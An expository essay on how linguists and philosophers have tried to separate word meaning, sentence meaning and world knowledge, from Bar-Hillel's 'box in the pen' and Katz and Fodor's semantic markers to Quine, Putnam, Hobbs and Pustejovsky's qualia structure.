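# The boundary between word meaning, sentence meaning and world knowledge in language understanding

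## Three kinds of knowledge in understanding a sentence

Readers understand a sentence by using their knowledge of its words, of their language's grammar and of the world the sentence describes. **Lexical meaning** is what a speaker knows about a word by knowing the language. **Sentence meaning** is what a sentence means because of its words and grammar, regardless of who says it or where. **World knowledge** is what people know or believe about things and events, as opposed to words. It is also called encyclopedic, background or common-sense knowledge.

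Scholars have long disputed whether these three kinds of knowledge are distinct and where the boundaries lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015), the dispute entered linguistics with late nineteenth-century philologists, who treated word meaning as psychological and so had to ask which parts of a person's mental life belong to it. Philosophers and psychologists later took up the question, and since the 1950s so have people who want computers to process language.

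### What follows from one sentence

Consider the sentence "Maria managed to park her van outside the bakery." A reader who meets it without any context will conclude, among other things, that:

- Maria parked a vehicle;
- parking it took some effort;
- the van is now stationary;
- Maria can drive;
- the bakery sells bread.

Knowing English is enough to infer "Maria parked a vehicle" from the sentence. A van is a kind of vehicle, anyone who manages to do something does it, and the word order shows that Maria did the parking. Inferring "Maria can drive" also requires knowledge of the world. No word in the sentence means that she has a licence or has had a lesson, and she might have released the handbrake and rolled the van down a slope to the kerb. Readers conclude that she can drive because people who park vans nearly always can. Inferring that the van is stationary requires both word meaning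 and world knowledge. Parking a vehicle brings it to rest, so the van was stationary when Maria finished. Inferring that it is still stationary requires knowing how long people usually leave vans parked, since she may have driven off an hour ago.

Grammar contributes to meaning through **compositionality**, the principle that a sentence gets its meaning from its parts and their arrangement. "The baker thanked Maria" and "Maria thanked the baker" have the same parts but differ in meaning because the parts are arranged differently. In the example, "outside" and "the bakery" together give a place. "Park" combines with the van and the place to give a kind of event, "managed to" turns that into a claim that the event happened despite some difficulty, and the past tense puts it before the moment of speaking. Because meaning builds up in this way, people can understand sentences that nobody has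 written before. Idioms are an exception, since the meaning of "kick the bucket" ("die") can't be worked out from its parts.

The written sentence does not always show how its words are grouped. "Outside the bakery" normally describes where Maria parked, but grammar also allows it to describe the van, as opposed to one at home. That second reading, which hardly anyone notices, leaves open where she parked. The words alone also don't settle whose van "her van" is, and researchers disagree about how much a sentence means without a context.

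### The cancellation test and the negation test

Linguists have more precise ways than intuition to sort such conclusions, and the central notion is **entailment**. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The cancellation test checks for this by asserting the first sentence, denying the second, and seeing whether the result is a contradiction. It is the first step in a decision chart that the linguist Chris Potts drew up for students at Stanford in *Diagnosing different kinds of meaning* (2024). One of his examples, "Kim managed to finish the exam, but she didn't finish it", contradicts itself, so the first half entails that Kim finished. "Maria managed to park her van outside the bakery, but she didn't park it" is also a contradiction, so the first half entails that she parked it. Ending the sentence with "though she can't drive" is surprising but not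 contradictory, and ending it with "and she has since driven off" isn't contradictory either. The first half therefore doesn't entail that Maria can drive or that the van is still there.

We can next negate the sentence and see what the speaker is still committed to. "Maria didn't manage to park her van outside the bakery" no longer commits the speaker to her having parked there. Potts calls this kind of conclusion, which disappears under negation, an at-issue entailment, and it is the point the speaker is putting forward. But the negated sentence still commits the speaker to there being a bakery and to Maria's having a van. These are **presuppositions**, which a sentence takes for granted and which normally survive negation. They also survive in a question ("Did Maria manage to park her van outside the bakery?") and in an if-clause ("If Maria managed to park her van outside the bakery, we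 can unload").

The effort is harder to classify. It looks like a presupposition because it survives negation: "Maria didn't manage to park" still suggests that she tried or that the space was tight. Potts's chart further separates such cases by whether the speaker can state the content beforehand without sounding repetitive. "Parking there is a struggle, but Maria managed it" sounds natural, which also points to presupposition. By contrast, the repetition grates in "Barbara is a linguist. Richard met Barbara, who is a linguist", and Potts classes that kind of content as conventional implicature. Exactly what "managed" presupposes is a separate question, because someone who managed to spill coffee on the map made no effort to do so. The word there conveys only that the outcome was unexpected.

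**Speaker meaning**, unlike the sentence meaning discussed so far, is what a particular speaker conveys by using a sentence on a particular occasion. Suppose that Maria is delivering flour, the baker telephones the shop to ask whether it has come, and the assistant replies, "Maria managed to park her van outside the bakery." The assistant has conveyed that the flour is there, or will be in a minute. This is an **implicature**, something a speaker suggests without stating it. In most cases the speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as the assistant could by adding "but she left the flour at the mill". In Potts's example, "Some cyclists wore spandex" suggests that not all of them did, until the speaker adds "in fact all". Cancellation is an imperfect test for implicature because, according to the slides for the same Stanford course, it can fail when it would make the speaker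 too uncooperative. The assistant's reply may sound wrong with the cancellation added, since it first suggests that the flour has come and then denies it, even though it contradicts nothing that was stated.

A more serious limit here is that the cancellation test does not distinguish "the flour is there" from "Maria can drive", since a speaker can withdraw either. The assistant meant the baker to gather that the flour had come, but was not trying to tell anyone about Maria's driving. The two conclusions differ in the speaker's intention, which neither test detects. The cancellation test shows whether a conclusion *must* follow, but not where a conclusion comes from when it follows without having to.

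### Does "bakery" mean a place that sells bread?

The last item on the list can't be clearly classified. Negation doesn't help, because what the bakery sells doesn't depend on whether Maria parks. Cancellation gives mixed results. "Maria managed to park her van outside the bakery, which sells no bread" is acceptable to anyone who thinks of a cake shop, or of an industrial bakery that supplies supermarkets and has no counter. "A bakery where nobody bakes anything" sounds closer to a contradiction, though people do call a shop a bakery when its loaves are baked elsewhere.

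A traditional rule of thumb excludes from a word's meaning anything that needs a "usually" or an "often". By that rule, selling bread is a fact about bakeries and not part of the meaning of "bakery". But a learner of English who thought that bakeries usually sold shoes would seem to have misunderstood the word rather than to be misinformed about shops. eCampusOntario's *The nature of lexical meaning*, part of an introductory linguistics textbook, describes the same problem with "chair". That a chair is for sitting on looks like part of the meaning, and that IKEA sells chairs does not, but the textbook leaves open the case of "it usually has four legs" and reports no consensus on where linguistic knowledge stops. Theories range from short definitions to the view that a word's meaning includes everything one knows about the thing.

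The problem also affects conclusions without a "usually" in them. Most speakers would infer "Kim is not a man" from "Kim is pregnant", and many would call this an entailment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some followers of the logician Richard Montague, who applied the methods of formal logic to natural language, objected that the inference rests on a biological generalization and does not belong to semantics. The cancellation test cannot settle this, because it shows only that a denial sounds wrong, which can happen when the denial misuses a word or when it contradicts a fact that everybody knows.

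### Bar-Hillel's pen

Machine translation turned this into a practical problem. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) estimated that researchers in the United States had spent about one and a half million dollars on it in 1958. Six years earlier, Bar-Hillel, a philosopher, had probably been the only person in the world working on it more than half time. Many groups were aiming at fully automatic, high-quality translation, by which Bar-Hillel meant translation as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human editor. Bar-Hillel thought they would never achieve this, and gave the reason in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

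Bar-Hillel's argument uses one example, "The box was in the pen." In the story, Little John has been looking for his toy box, finds it in the pen, and is very happy. If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, every competent reader immediately picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so. The difficulty is in determining which meaning the word has in this context, so any program that had to make sense of the story would face it, even if it didn't translate anything.

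In a 1949 memorandum that did much to start machine translation research, Warren Weaver suggested that one could decide the meaning of a word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds for intelligent readers, for whom people write articles and books, and that Weaver had extended it to machines without argument. Readers know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, and the machine lacks this knowledge. A second pair of sentences shows how little the neighbouring words help by themselves. In "The pen was in the inkstand" the pen is for writing, whereas in "The inkstand was in the pen" it is an enclosure. The two sentences contain the same words in a different order, and the order helps only a reader who knows the sizes of things.

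This knowledge makes the playpen reading very likely but not certain, as Bar-Hillel saw. The example paragraph might come from a fairy tale or a dream, and a writer can always add that the pen was a fountain pen as big as a house. The rest of the text may overturn the playpen reading, just as it may overturn the assumption that Maria can drive.

Colleagues usually replied that one could give the machine the missing facts. Bar-Hillel dismissed this as a demand for a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". He objected mainly because no store of facts could be complete, and less because of its size. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them instead of keeping them all in memory. Macklovitch (1996) makes the same point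 about the pen example, where a program needs to know the sizes of the objects and reason from them about what can be inside what.

The appendix's conclusion is milder than its title. Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur and allowed that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he concluded that as long as they sometimes occur, a translation service meant to match a qualified human translator will need a person to check its output.

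There are two claims here, and the first has held up better. It is that finding the meaning of a sentence can require knowledge of the world. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, accepted this and agreed that a complete database of world knowledge was infeasible, but held that an incomplete one would still be useful. The second claim, that no program could ever find such meanings, seemed plausible for a long time. He et al. (2020), in *The Box is in the Pen*, tested neural translation systems on ambiguities that take common sense to resolve and found an accuracy of at most 60.1%.

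Bar-Hillel's conclusion no longer looks sound, at least for his original example. *Language models imply world models* (2026), a February post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, reports a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude took "pen" to mean a playpen or an animal pen, explaining that a box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel's argument was presumably in Claude's training data, so the blogger also tried less famous ambiguities, such as "suit" in "what suit was the king", where Claude gave the playing-card reading. An informal trial like this is thin evidence, but a model trained on an enormous quantity of text has something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought impossible, without anyone having to compile it fact by fact.

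A system may have the world knowledge a sentence requires and still fail to use it. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs that strong systems translate badly, on the view that ordinary tests have become too easy to tell good systems apart. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although holders of a men's record are men. Contributors could submit an example only if most of the systems on display failed it, so the scores describe hard cases and are a poor guide to everyday translation. Even the best model got only about 40% right. When models were shown the rule used to check each example, such as an instruction to make sure that the nurses are not women, average success rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, partly because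 some rules all but give the answer away. When the models had to write the rules themselves, they reached only 13.0%, so much of the difficulty lay in noticing what the sentence required.

Zouhar and colleagues also sorted the sources of difficulty into linguistic ones, such as words with several meanings, and extra-linguistic ones, such as knowledge of cultural artefacts. Bar-Hillel's "pen" would be a linguistic difficulty on this scheme, yet readers resolve it by knowing the size of toy boxes. This raises two questions. Is there a line between knowing a language and knowing about the world, or do people draw one for convenience, in different places for different purposes? And does a test of understanding, for people or machines, need such a line to measure anything?

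## Where a word's meaning ends and facts about the world begin

People who distinguish knowing a word from knowing about the thing it names often compare the two to a dictionary and an encyclopedia. A dictionary entry for "lemon" needs only enough detail to show what the word means, while an encyclopedia article can also cover the lemon trade and the history of lemonade. The dictionary view holds that speakers store word meanings separately from the rest of what they know, while the encyclopedic view holds that they have a single body of knowledge, which a dictionary definition abridges.

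### Katz and Fodor's dictionary

Katz and Fodor (1963) stated the dictionary view most explicitly in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Noam Chomsky was developing a theory of grammar as a system of rules, and they wanted a theory of meaning to go with it. Speakers can understand sentences they have never encountered, so they must know rules for working out what a sentence means.

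Katz and Fodor asked how much of people's ability to understand sentences grammar leaves unexplained. They imagined two groups of people receiving a letter that contains a single English sentence. The letter is anonymous so that nobody can use information about who wrote it or why. The first group speaks English, while the second doesn't but has a perfect grammar of it. Semantics has to explain whatever the first group can do with the sentence that the second can't. English speakers notice that "The bill is large" could be about a debt or a beak, and that "The bill is large but need not be paid" can only be about a debt. They find "The paint is silent" peculiar, and they can tell which other sentences are paraphrases of the one in the letter.

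To explain these abilities, Katz and Fodor split each sense of a word into two sorts of component. **Semantic markers**, such as "human" and "male", recur throughout the vocabulary and account for relations between words. "Uncle" and "aunt", like "bull" and "cow", differ only in that one has "male" where the other has "female". A **distinguisher** holds whatever is left over and peculiar to one sense. The entry for the noun "bachelor" has four senses:

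| Semantic markers | Distinguisher |
|---|---|
| human, male | has never married |
| human, male | young knight who serves under another knight's banner |
| human | has a first university degree |
| animal, male | young fur seal with no mate in the breeding season |

Removing "male" and "female" from the system would make "uncle" and "aunt" synonyms and erase similar distinctions throughout the dictionary, whereas removing the distinguisher about seals would eliminate only one sense of one word.

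Some entries also have a **selectional restriction**, a limit on the kind of thing the word can combine with. "Colourful" meaning "having bright colours" needs a physical object or a social activity, while "colourful" meaning "vivid, full of character" needs an aesthetic object or a social activity. "Ball" can be a dance, a round object or a missile from a cannon. The two senses of "colourful" and three senses of "ball" give six combinations, but the restrictions leave four, because only the dance can be colourful in the "vivid" sense. If no combination survives, as in "The paint is silent", the sentence is anomalous. Restrictions operate only on markers, so the theory cannot use a distinguisher to choose between senses.

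Katz and Fodor deliberately kept world knowledge out of their semantic theory. They imagined two shop signs, "Our store sells alligator shoes" and "Our store sells horse shoes". People take the first to mean shoes made from alligators and the second to mean shoes for horses because they know that horses wear shoes and alligators don't. Katz and Fodor had also made a party game in which one player supplied an obscure fact and the others tried to invent an ambiguous sentence whose meaning the fact would settle. Since practically any fact could matter, a theory of how people pick the right reading in context would have to include everything that speakers know. Nobody could write such a theory, and it could not separate knowledge of the language from knowledge of the world. Katz and Fodor therefore limited semantics to working out which readings a sentence can have by itself. Bar-Hillel's case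 against fully automatic translation had started from nearly the same premise three years earlier.

### Bolinger's reply

Katz and Fodor's dictionary was still supposed to rule out readings that speakers reject, such as taking "The old bachelor finally died" to be about a young knight. The entry above can't do this, because "young" is part of a distinguisher, where restrictions have no effect. Katz and Fodor therefore made "young" a marker in the senses for the knight and the seal. In general, they proposed turning information into markers when that would let the theory resolve an ambiguity that speakers resolve, and stopping when the gain no longer justified the added complexity.

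In *The atomization of meaning* (1965), the linguist Dwight Bolinger attacked this division between markers and distinguishers. He objected that world knowledge disambiguates sentences too, so there is no natural point at which to stop turning parts of the distinguisher into markers. In "The bachelor slid off the rocks and swam after a herring", the bachelor is obviously a seal, and Katz and Fodor would have to make "lives in the sea" a marker to explain this. Other sentences will require the same for each remaining part of the distinguisher, until nothing is left in it. Facts that no dictionary contains then qualify as markers just as well, as the party game had already shown.

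Katz and Fodor could answer that their theory has to resolve only what people resolve by knowing the language. But a reader who rules out the knight sense of "bachelor" in "the old bachelor" may be relying on the word's meaning or on a belief about medieval careers, and would understand the phrase the same way in either case. Katz and Fodor's evidence was how speakers understand sentences, which doesn't show what kind of knowledge the speakers used. Linguists eventually gave up the theory for other reasons as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one was that its markers can't express simple logical properties of words, such as that if Ann is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Ann's.

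### Quine on truths of meaning

Knowing which truths hold because of meaning alone would help separate a word's meaning from facts about the world. Philosophers call these truths **analytic** and contrast them with **synthetic** truths, which depend on facts. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that nobody had managed to explain the difference.

The philosopher W. V. Quine accepted truths of logic such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married", as long as "no" and "un-" keep their meanings. He found the truth of "No bachelor is married" harder to explain. The sentence becomes a truth of logic if one replaces "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", so this account of analytic truth works only if someone can first explain what makes two expressions synonymous. Quine considered several explanations.

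Lexicographers define "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because they have observed that people already use the two alike, so their definition reports a synonymy that existed before it. A definition creates a synonymy only when it introduces a new abbreviation.

Quine next tried defining synonyms as expressions that can replace each other without making a true sentence false, setting aside sentences about the word itself, such as "'Bachelor' has fewer than ten letters". The test runs into trouble with pairs like "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with a heart also has a kidney and vice versa, the phrases are interchangeable in every plain statement of fact, yet they differ in meaning. The word "necessarily" can separate them. Necessarily, all creatures with a heart have a heart, but it isn't necessary that they have a kidney. However, Quine argued that "necessarily"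 here has to mean that the statement is analytic, which was the notion he was trying to explain. He compared the form of this argument to "a closed curve in space".

Artificial languages seemed to offer a way to separate meaning from fact, since logicians such as Rudolf Carnap could write rules of meaning for them. Quine answered that such rules select some of the true statements, and that only the heading above the rules marks those statements as truths of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap responded in 1952 with "meaning postulates", one of which stipulates that "married" does not apply to anything "bachelor" applies to. Carnap thought that postulates expressed their writer's intentions, which might not match ordinary usage. Postulates therefore do separate meaning from fact, but only where a theorist has decided to draw the line.

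Quine also argued that observations do not confirm or refute sentences one at a time. When a prediction fails, scientists can give up the hypothesis, doubt the instruments or, in an extreme case, revise their mathematics. No sentence is immune to revision, so apparent truths of meaning may just be the beliefs people would give up last.

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956). They argued that philosophers who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on how to apply them to sentences they have never discussed, which would be strange if there were no difference between the two. They also thought Quine asked too much in demanding a definition that used no related notion, since few interesting words have one. They explained the distinction informally with two remarks about a neighbour's three-year-old. If someone says that the child understands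 Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic, we don't believe it, but we know what it would be like for it to be true. If someone says that the child is an adult, we don't know what to make of it, and wonder whether the speaker is using "adult" in some special sense. As for revision, someone who came to accept "Some bachelors are married" would have changed the meaning of a word rather than learned something new about bachelors.

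Their reply is convincing about the clear cases. Quine accepted that people have such intuitions but denied that anyone could turn them into a scientifically respectable criterion. He later allowed that people who learn the word "bachelor" thereby learn that bachelors are unmarried. Other cases remain unclear, such as whether the step from "Kim is pregnant" to "Kim is not a man" rests on word meaning or on facts about the world. Quine could not say whether "Everything green is extended" (takes up space) was analytic. He had no doubt about what "green" and "extended" meant, so he blamed the word "analytic".

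### Lemons, elms and experts

"Bachelor" is unusually easy to define. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1970) guessed that the traditional account, on which a definition gives a word's meaning, is right for perhaps three hundred words and wrong for tens of thousands. He was most interested in words for natural kinds, such as "lemon", "tiger" and "gold". If being yellow were part of the definition of "lemon", a green lemon would be a contradiction, which it isn't. Defining a lemon as something that belongs to a kind whose *normal* members are yellow also fails. The lemons in the shops could be diseased specimens of a fruit that is normally blue, or a gas in the atmosphere could turn every lemon blue, and they would still be lemons. In Katz's theory, "All cats are animals" is true because of what the words mean. Putnam answered that if cats turned out to be robots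 controlled from Mars, they would still be cats, and we would have been wrong to think they were animals.

Putnam thought that "lemon" does have a meaning, since people manage to teach one another the word, usually with a few facts. For natural kinds these facts describe a **stereotype**, a simplified and conventional picture of a normal member of the kind, which for lemons includes yellow peel and a tart taste. Someone who lacks the stereotype doesn't know how to use the word, but a particular lemon need not fit the stereotype, which may not even be true. If all lemons turned blue, people would at first say "Lemons have turned blue", with surprise, and "lemon" would keep its meaning. The meaning would change only later, if the lemons stayed blue and people came to associate the word with blue peel.

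The stereotype associated with a word often doesn't determine what the word applies to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam wrote that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. His word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, because other English speakers could tell them apart. Putnam called this reliance on other speakers the **division of linguistic labour**. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word "gold", but only some people need to know how to test whether a ring is gold, and the rest can ask them.

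If Putnam is right, "the meaning of the word" could be either of two things, and neither resembles Katz and Fodor's entry. One is what an individual has to know, which includes a picture of the world that may be out of date. The other is what the word applies to, which depends on the world itself and on experts. So Putnam saw nothing wrong with dictionaries that print colour samples or the atomic weight of aluminium beside the "purely linguistic" information. Chomsky has objected that ordinary use doesn't follow hidden structure this closely. People will call a liquid "water" even if it contains a smaller proportion of H2O than tea, which they don't call "water".

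### The encyclopedic view

John Haiman's *Dictionaries and Encyclopedias* (1980) rejected, in principle, any line between a word's meaning and facts about the world. Haiman examined the contrasts that people had used to draw one, including linguistic and cultural knowledge, essence and accident, and analytic and synthetic truth, and argued that none of them separates the two. On this view, a dictionary is an encyclopedia with brief entries. Haiman granted that the distinction works well in practice for people who compile and sell reference books.

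Charles Fillmore came to a similar view by studying verbs. In his **frame semantics**, later the basis of a large annotated database called FrameNet, a word evokes a type of situation, or frame, and nobody can understand the word without knowing about that situation. The standard example is buying and selling, whose frame has a buyer, a seller, goods and money. "Carl bought the strawberries from Dana", "Dana sold Carl the strawberries", "Carl paid Dana two pounds" and "The strawberries cost Carl two pounds" can all describe one event, and each verb puts different participants in the foreground. A list of components could record that the strawberries go one way and the money the other, but that would also be true if Carl and Dana had exchanged gifts. An agreement about ownership and price makes it a sale, and a person from a society without such agreements would have to learn about them to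 learn the verb.

Fillmore treated "bachelor" in the same way. "Unmarried man" fits the Pope and a man who has lived with the same partner for thirty years, but people hesitate to call either of them a bachelor. According to Fillmore, the word assumes a society in which people expect men to marry at around a certain age, and these men don't fit that assumption. A defender of definitions can reply that the Pope *is* a bachelor and that calling him one is just misleading, in which case the oddness comes from speaker meaning. Both accounts explain the hesitation, but Fillmore's attributes more of it to the word itself.

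If everything people know about lemons were part of what "lemon" means to them, as the encyclopedic view holds, a fruit farmer and a child would mean different things by the word, and its meaning for the farmer would change with every new discovery. Ronald Langacker addressed this problem in *Foundations of Cognitive Grammar* (1987) by arguing that some knowledge is more central to a word's meaning, for instance because more speakers share it or because it is true of the whole kind and not just of one example. The farmer and the child can then share most of a meaning, but the difference between word meaning and world knowledge becomes a matter of degree.

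Anna Wierzbicka agreed that everyday words have rich meanings but thought those meanings had limits. In *Lexicography and Conceptual Analysis* (1985), she gave words such as "cup" definitions many lines long. *Semantics: Primes and Universals* (1996) proposed about sixty simple concepts for building all such definitions, each meant to have a word in every language. The evidence for what a definition should include comes from the language. English speakers say "quiet as a mouse" and talk about "mousy" hair, which suggests that being quiet and a dull brown is part of their concept of a mouse. No ordinary expression depends on how long mice are pregnant, so the definition can leave that fact to an encyclopedia.

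This method doesn't require anyone to know which truths are analytic, and it handles Putnam's stereotypes well, since false beliefs can show up in a language as easily as true ones. But the linguistic evidence is uneven, because people still say "blind as a bat" when they know that bats can see, and some words, such as "molybdenum", have no idioms to examine. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also point out that Wierzbicka's definition of "sad" fits "frustrated", "upset" and "annoyed" just as well, and that the list of basic concepts varies between versions of the theory.

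### Three tests on four words

All these positions depend on some way of deciding whether a fact belongs to a word's meaning. The contradiction test applies the cancellation test from the previous section to single words, by checking whether people contradict themselves if they use the word and deny the fact. The "but" test, which Alan Cruse used in *Lexical Semantics* (1986), relies on "but" signaling a clash with expectations. "It's a dog, but it barks" sounds odd because anyone who hears "dog" already expects barking. A third test is to ask what people must know before others will accept that they know the word.

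| Fact | Is denying it a contradiction? | Does it sound odd after "but"? | Must every speaker know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelors are unmarried | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lemons are yellow | No | Yes | Yes, as a stereotype |
| Water is H2O | Only to people who know some chemistry | Only to people who know some chemistry | No |
| Selling something means getting money for it | To most people, though "She sold it for a dozen eggs" is possible | Yes | Yes |

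The tests give the same result for "bachelor", which may be why it is such a common example. For other words, their results differ. The contradiction test excludes yellow peel from the meaning of "lemon", although someone who pictured lemons as purple would hardly know the word. For "water", the contradiction test gives different results for different people, depending on their education rather than their command of English.

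The "but" test counts too much as part of a word's meaning, because it detects expectations of every kind, including prejudices. "He's a bachelor, but his kitchen is filthy" sounds odd to anyone who expects unmarried men to be untidy, yet few people would include that expectation in the definition of "bachelor".

A better test of what belongs to a word's meaning is what every speaker must know to understand it, which correctly leaves out the chemistry of water. But if this shared knowledge were the whole of meaning, "elm" and "beech" would be synonyms for everyone who, like Putnam, can't tell the two trees apart. The test also includes some world knowledge, since understanding "sell" requires knowing about money. And practically everyone who knows the word "water" also knows that water comes out of taps. To exclude the taps, we have to say that people *could* know the word without knowing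 about them, and this relies on a prior idea of what knowing the word involves. That is close to the circularity Quine found in attempts to explain analyticity.

### Hobbs's seven statements

Jerry Hobbs, in *Word Meaning and World Knowledge*, a handbook chapter, approaches the problem by laying out seven statements, which run from grammar to an accident of history:

1. A noun phrase followed by a verb phrase makes a clause.
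2. The transitive verb "moves" expresses a relation between what its subject describes and what its object describes.
3. If one thing moves another, it causes a change in the other's state or location.
4. Something that changes to a new state or location is no longer in the old one.
5. A physical object that moves another through a fluid has to apply force against the fluid's resistance.
6. People use barges to carry goods over water.
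7. The wreckage of Flight 1549 reached New Jersey on a barge.

The first is a rule of syntax, and the second is the sort of thing a lexicon has to contain. The third connects the verb to a theory of cause and change. The fourth belongs to that theory and would be true even if English had no verb "move". The fifth is everyday physics, the sixth gives the purpose of an artefact, and the seventh happened once, after an airliner came down in the Hudson River in 2009. Many linguists have thought that the study of word meaning needs a principled boundary somewhere between the second and the seventh.

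Some who could not find a boundary between word meaning and world knowledge saw little hope for the study of meaning. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield argued in 1933 that defining every word accurately would require accurate scientific knowledge of everything in the speakers' world. This might be possible for "salt", but not for "love" or "hate", and Bloomfield expected meaning to remain the weak point of linguistics until human knowledge advanced much further. Seventeen years after the dictionary paper with Katz, Fodor similarly argued that a theory of word meaning would have to wait for a complete science of the world.

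Hobbs answers that speakers don't have a complete science either, yet they can talk to one another. The theory needs only their common-sense beliefs, and people have been writing those down for decades. Cyc, a project that began in the mid-1980s, has accumulated millions of hand-written rules. Open Mind Common Sense asked volunteers to finish sentences such as "Water can ...", which someone might complete with "put out fires".

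Fodor also argued in 1983 that the mind processes grammar in a sealed-off system that uses only limited information. But when people decide what to believe, they can draw on anything they know, since an analogy may connect any two subjects. In his view, science can study the sealed-off system but has little hope of studying the rest. In reply, Hobbs cites experiments in which readers and listeners seem to use both kinds of knowledge at the same time. Hobbs also rejects the idea that lexical knowledge is special because computers can process it efficiently. Inferring that a car is a vehicle is quick because the rule has a simple form, but "Cars are expensive" is a fact about the world and has the same form.

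Hobbs's main argument is that the seven statements all express the same kind of knowledge. Words are things in the world, like barges and New Jersey, and lexical knowledge is "ordinary knowledge where the entities in question are words". One can write all seven statements in the same logical notation and reason from them in the same way. The notation can also handle stereotypes, by adding to a rule such as "Birds fly" a condition that fails for penguins. Dividing the list is therefore a choice of research strategy, which marks off a problem small and coherent enough to work on. Hobbs sees this kind of choice in the work of the linguist James Pustejovsky, who put facts like the sixth statement into the meanings of nouns.

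Hobbs's treatment of the verb "range" shows how little a word may contribute to a sentence's meaning. Things range from one point to another if some are at the first point, some are at the second, and all are on the scale between them. This definition isn't specific to distance or disease, so it covers both buffalo that range from Texas to Saskatchewan and cases of hepatitis that range from moderate to severe. Readers have to supply the right scale for each sentence from what they know about maps or illness.

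Two facts written in the same notation can still differ in other ways. The second statement is true only because English speakers go on using "moves" as they do, whereas no change in English would let a barge move through water without resistance. This difference classifies the statements at either end of the list well enough, and it is what most people have in mind when they insist that there must be a line. It is less useful for the third statement, which is partly about a verb and partly about causes, or for "Bachelors are unmarried". Most of the dispute has been about statements like these, and for them Hobbs's conclusion seems right. Anyone who counts them as lexical needs a reason, and a reason that satisfies a lexicographer may be of no use to a grammarian or a programmer.

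## How word meanings adjust when they are combined

English speakers understand at once that "John drank the bottle" means John drank what was in the bottle. Linguists call this **coercion**, the reinterpretation of a word so that it fits the word it combines with. Katz and Fodor's theory has no place for coercion, because in it a selectional restriction either lets two words combine or makes the combination anomalous. Since people drink liquids and a bottle is a piece of glass, "John drank the bottle" should then be as peculiar as "The paint is silent".

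Katz and Fodor could have listed "contents of a bottle" as a second sense of "bottle", with similar entries for "cup", "jug" and "barrel". A list helps less with "Sarah began the book". Listeners take Sarah to have begun reading the book, or perhaps writing it, but dictionaries don't give "reading of a book" as a sense of "book". Listeners infer the activity from what they know about books, yet it affects whether the sentence is true. If Sarah bought the book yesterday and hasn't opened it, most people would say she hasn't begun it.

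| Phrase | What the grammar supplies | Mismatch | Knowledge that repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah began the book | Sarah does the beginning, and the book is what she begins | People begin activities, and a book is an object | People read books and write them |
| John drank the bottle | John does the drinking, and the bottle is what he drinks | People drink liquids, and a bottle is a container | Bottles hold drinks |
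| stone lion | "Stone" modifies "lion" | Lions are animals, and no animal consists of stone | Sculptors make likenesses of animals |
| fake gun | "Fake" modifies "gun" | A fake gun is not a gun | What guns look like, and why someone might want a thing that passes for one |

Hogeweg and Vicente (2020) reviewed the evidence from such cases in *On the nature of the lexicon* and pointed out that noticing a mismatch and repairing it can take different amounts of knowledge. When a waiter says "The ham sandwich wants the bill", listeners need only the crude distinction between things that can want and things that can't to notice that something is wrong. To work out that the waiter means the customer, they need to know about restaurants and how people order in them. "Drank the bottle" is easier to repair, since everyone knows that bottles hold drinks, but the mismatch is subtler because a bottle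 and a pint of milk are both physical objects, and only a category as specific as "drinkable" separates them.

### Four facts about a book

James Pustejovsky's *The Generative Lexicon* (1995) contains the best-known attempt to explain such repairs without putting everything people know into the dictionary. Pustejovsky gave each noun a **qualia structure**, a set of answers to four questions that go back to Aristotle's four causes. Each answer is a quale:

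- The *formal* quale gives the kind of thing it is. A book is a physical object that carries information.
- The *constitutive* quale gives its material or parts, such as pages.
- The *telic* quale gives its purpose. Books are for reading.
- The *agentive* quale gives its origin. Somebody writes a book.

With this entry for "book", one can derive "began reading the book" as follows, in simplified notation:

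1. The grammar makes "Sarah" the subject of "began" and "the book" its object.
2. The entry for "begin" requires the object to describe an event. "Sarah began the race" meets this requirement immediately, as a race is an event.
3. "The book" describes a thing, so it can't combine with "began" as it stands.
4. A coercion rule allows an event from the noun's own qualia structure to take the noun's place. The formal and constitutive qualia contain no events. The telic quale contains *read(x, the book)*, where *x* is a reader whom the entry leaves open.
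5. "Began" combines with this event to give *begin(Sarah, read(x, the book))*.
6. People who begin an activity normally carry it out themselves, so *x* is Sarah. The result is *begin(Sarah, read(Sarah, the book))*, or "Sarah began reading the book".

Using the agentive quale at step 4 instead produces "Sarah began writing the book." The lexicon allows both readings, so the choice between them depends on context. If Sarah is a novelist with a new contract, she more likely began writing it.

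The theory also explains why some similar sentences sound worse. "John began the dictionary" can mean that John began compiling it, but hardly that he began reading it, because people consult dictionaries rather than read them through. "Mary began the rock" has no obvious meaning, since rocks have no purpose and nobody makes them, though the sentence works if Mary is a rock climber. Pustejovsky regarded these differences as facts about English and not just about dictionaries and rocks. He proposed that sentences can be more or less well formed in meaning, as they can be in grammar.

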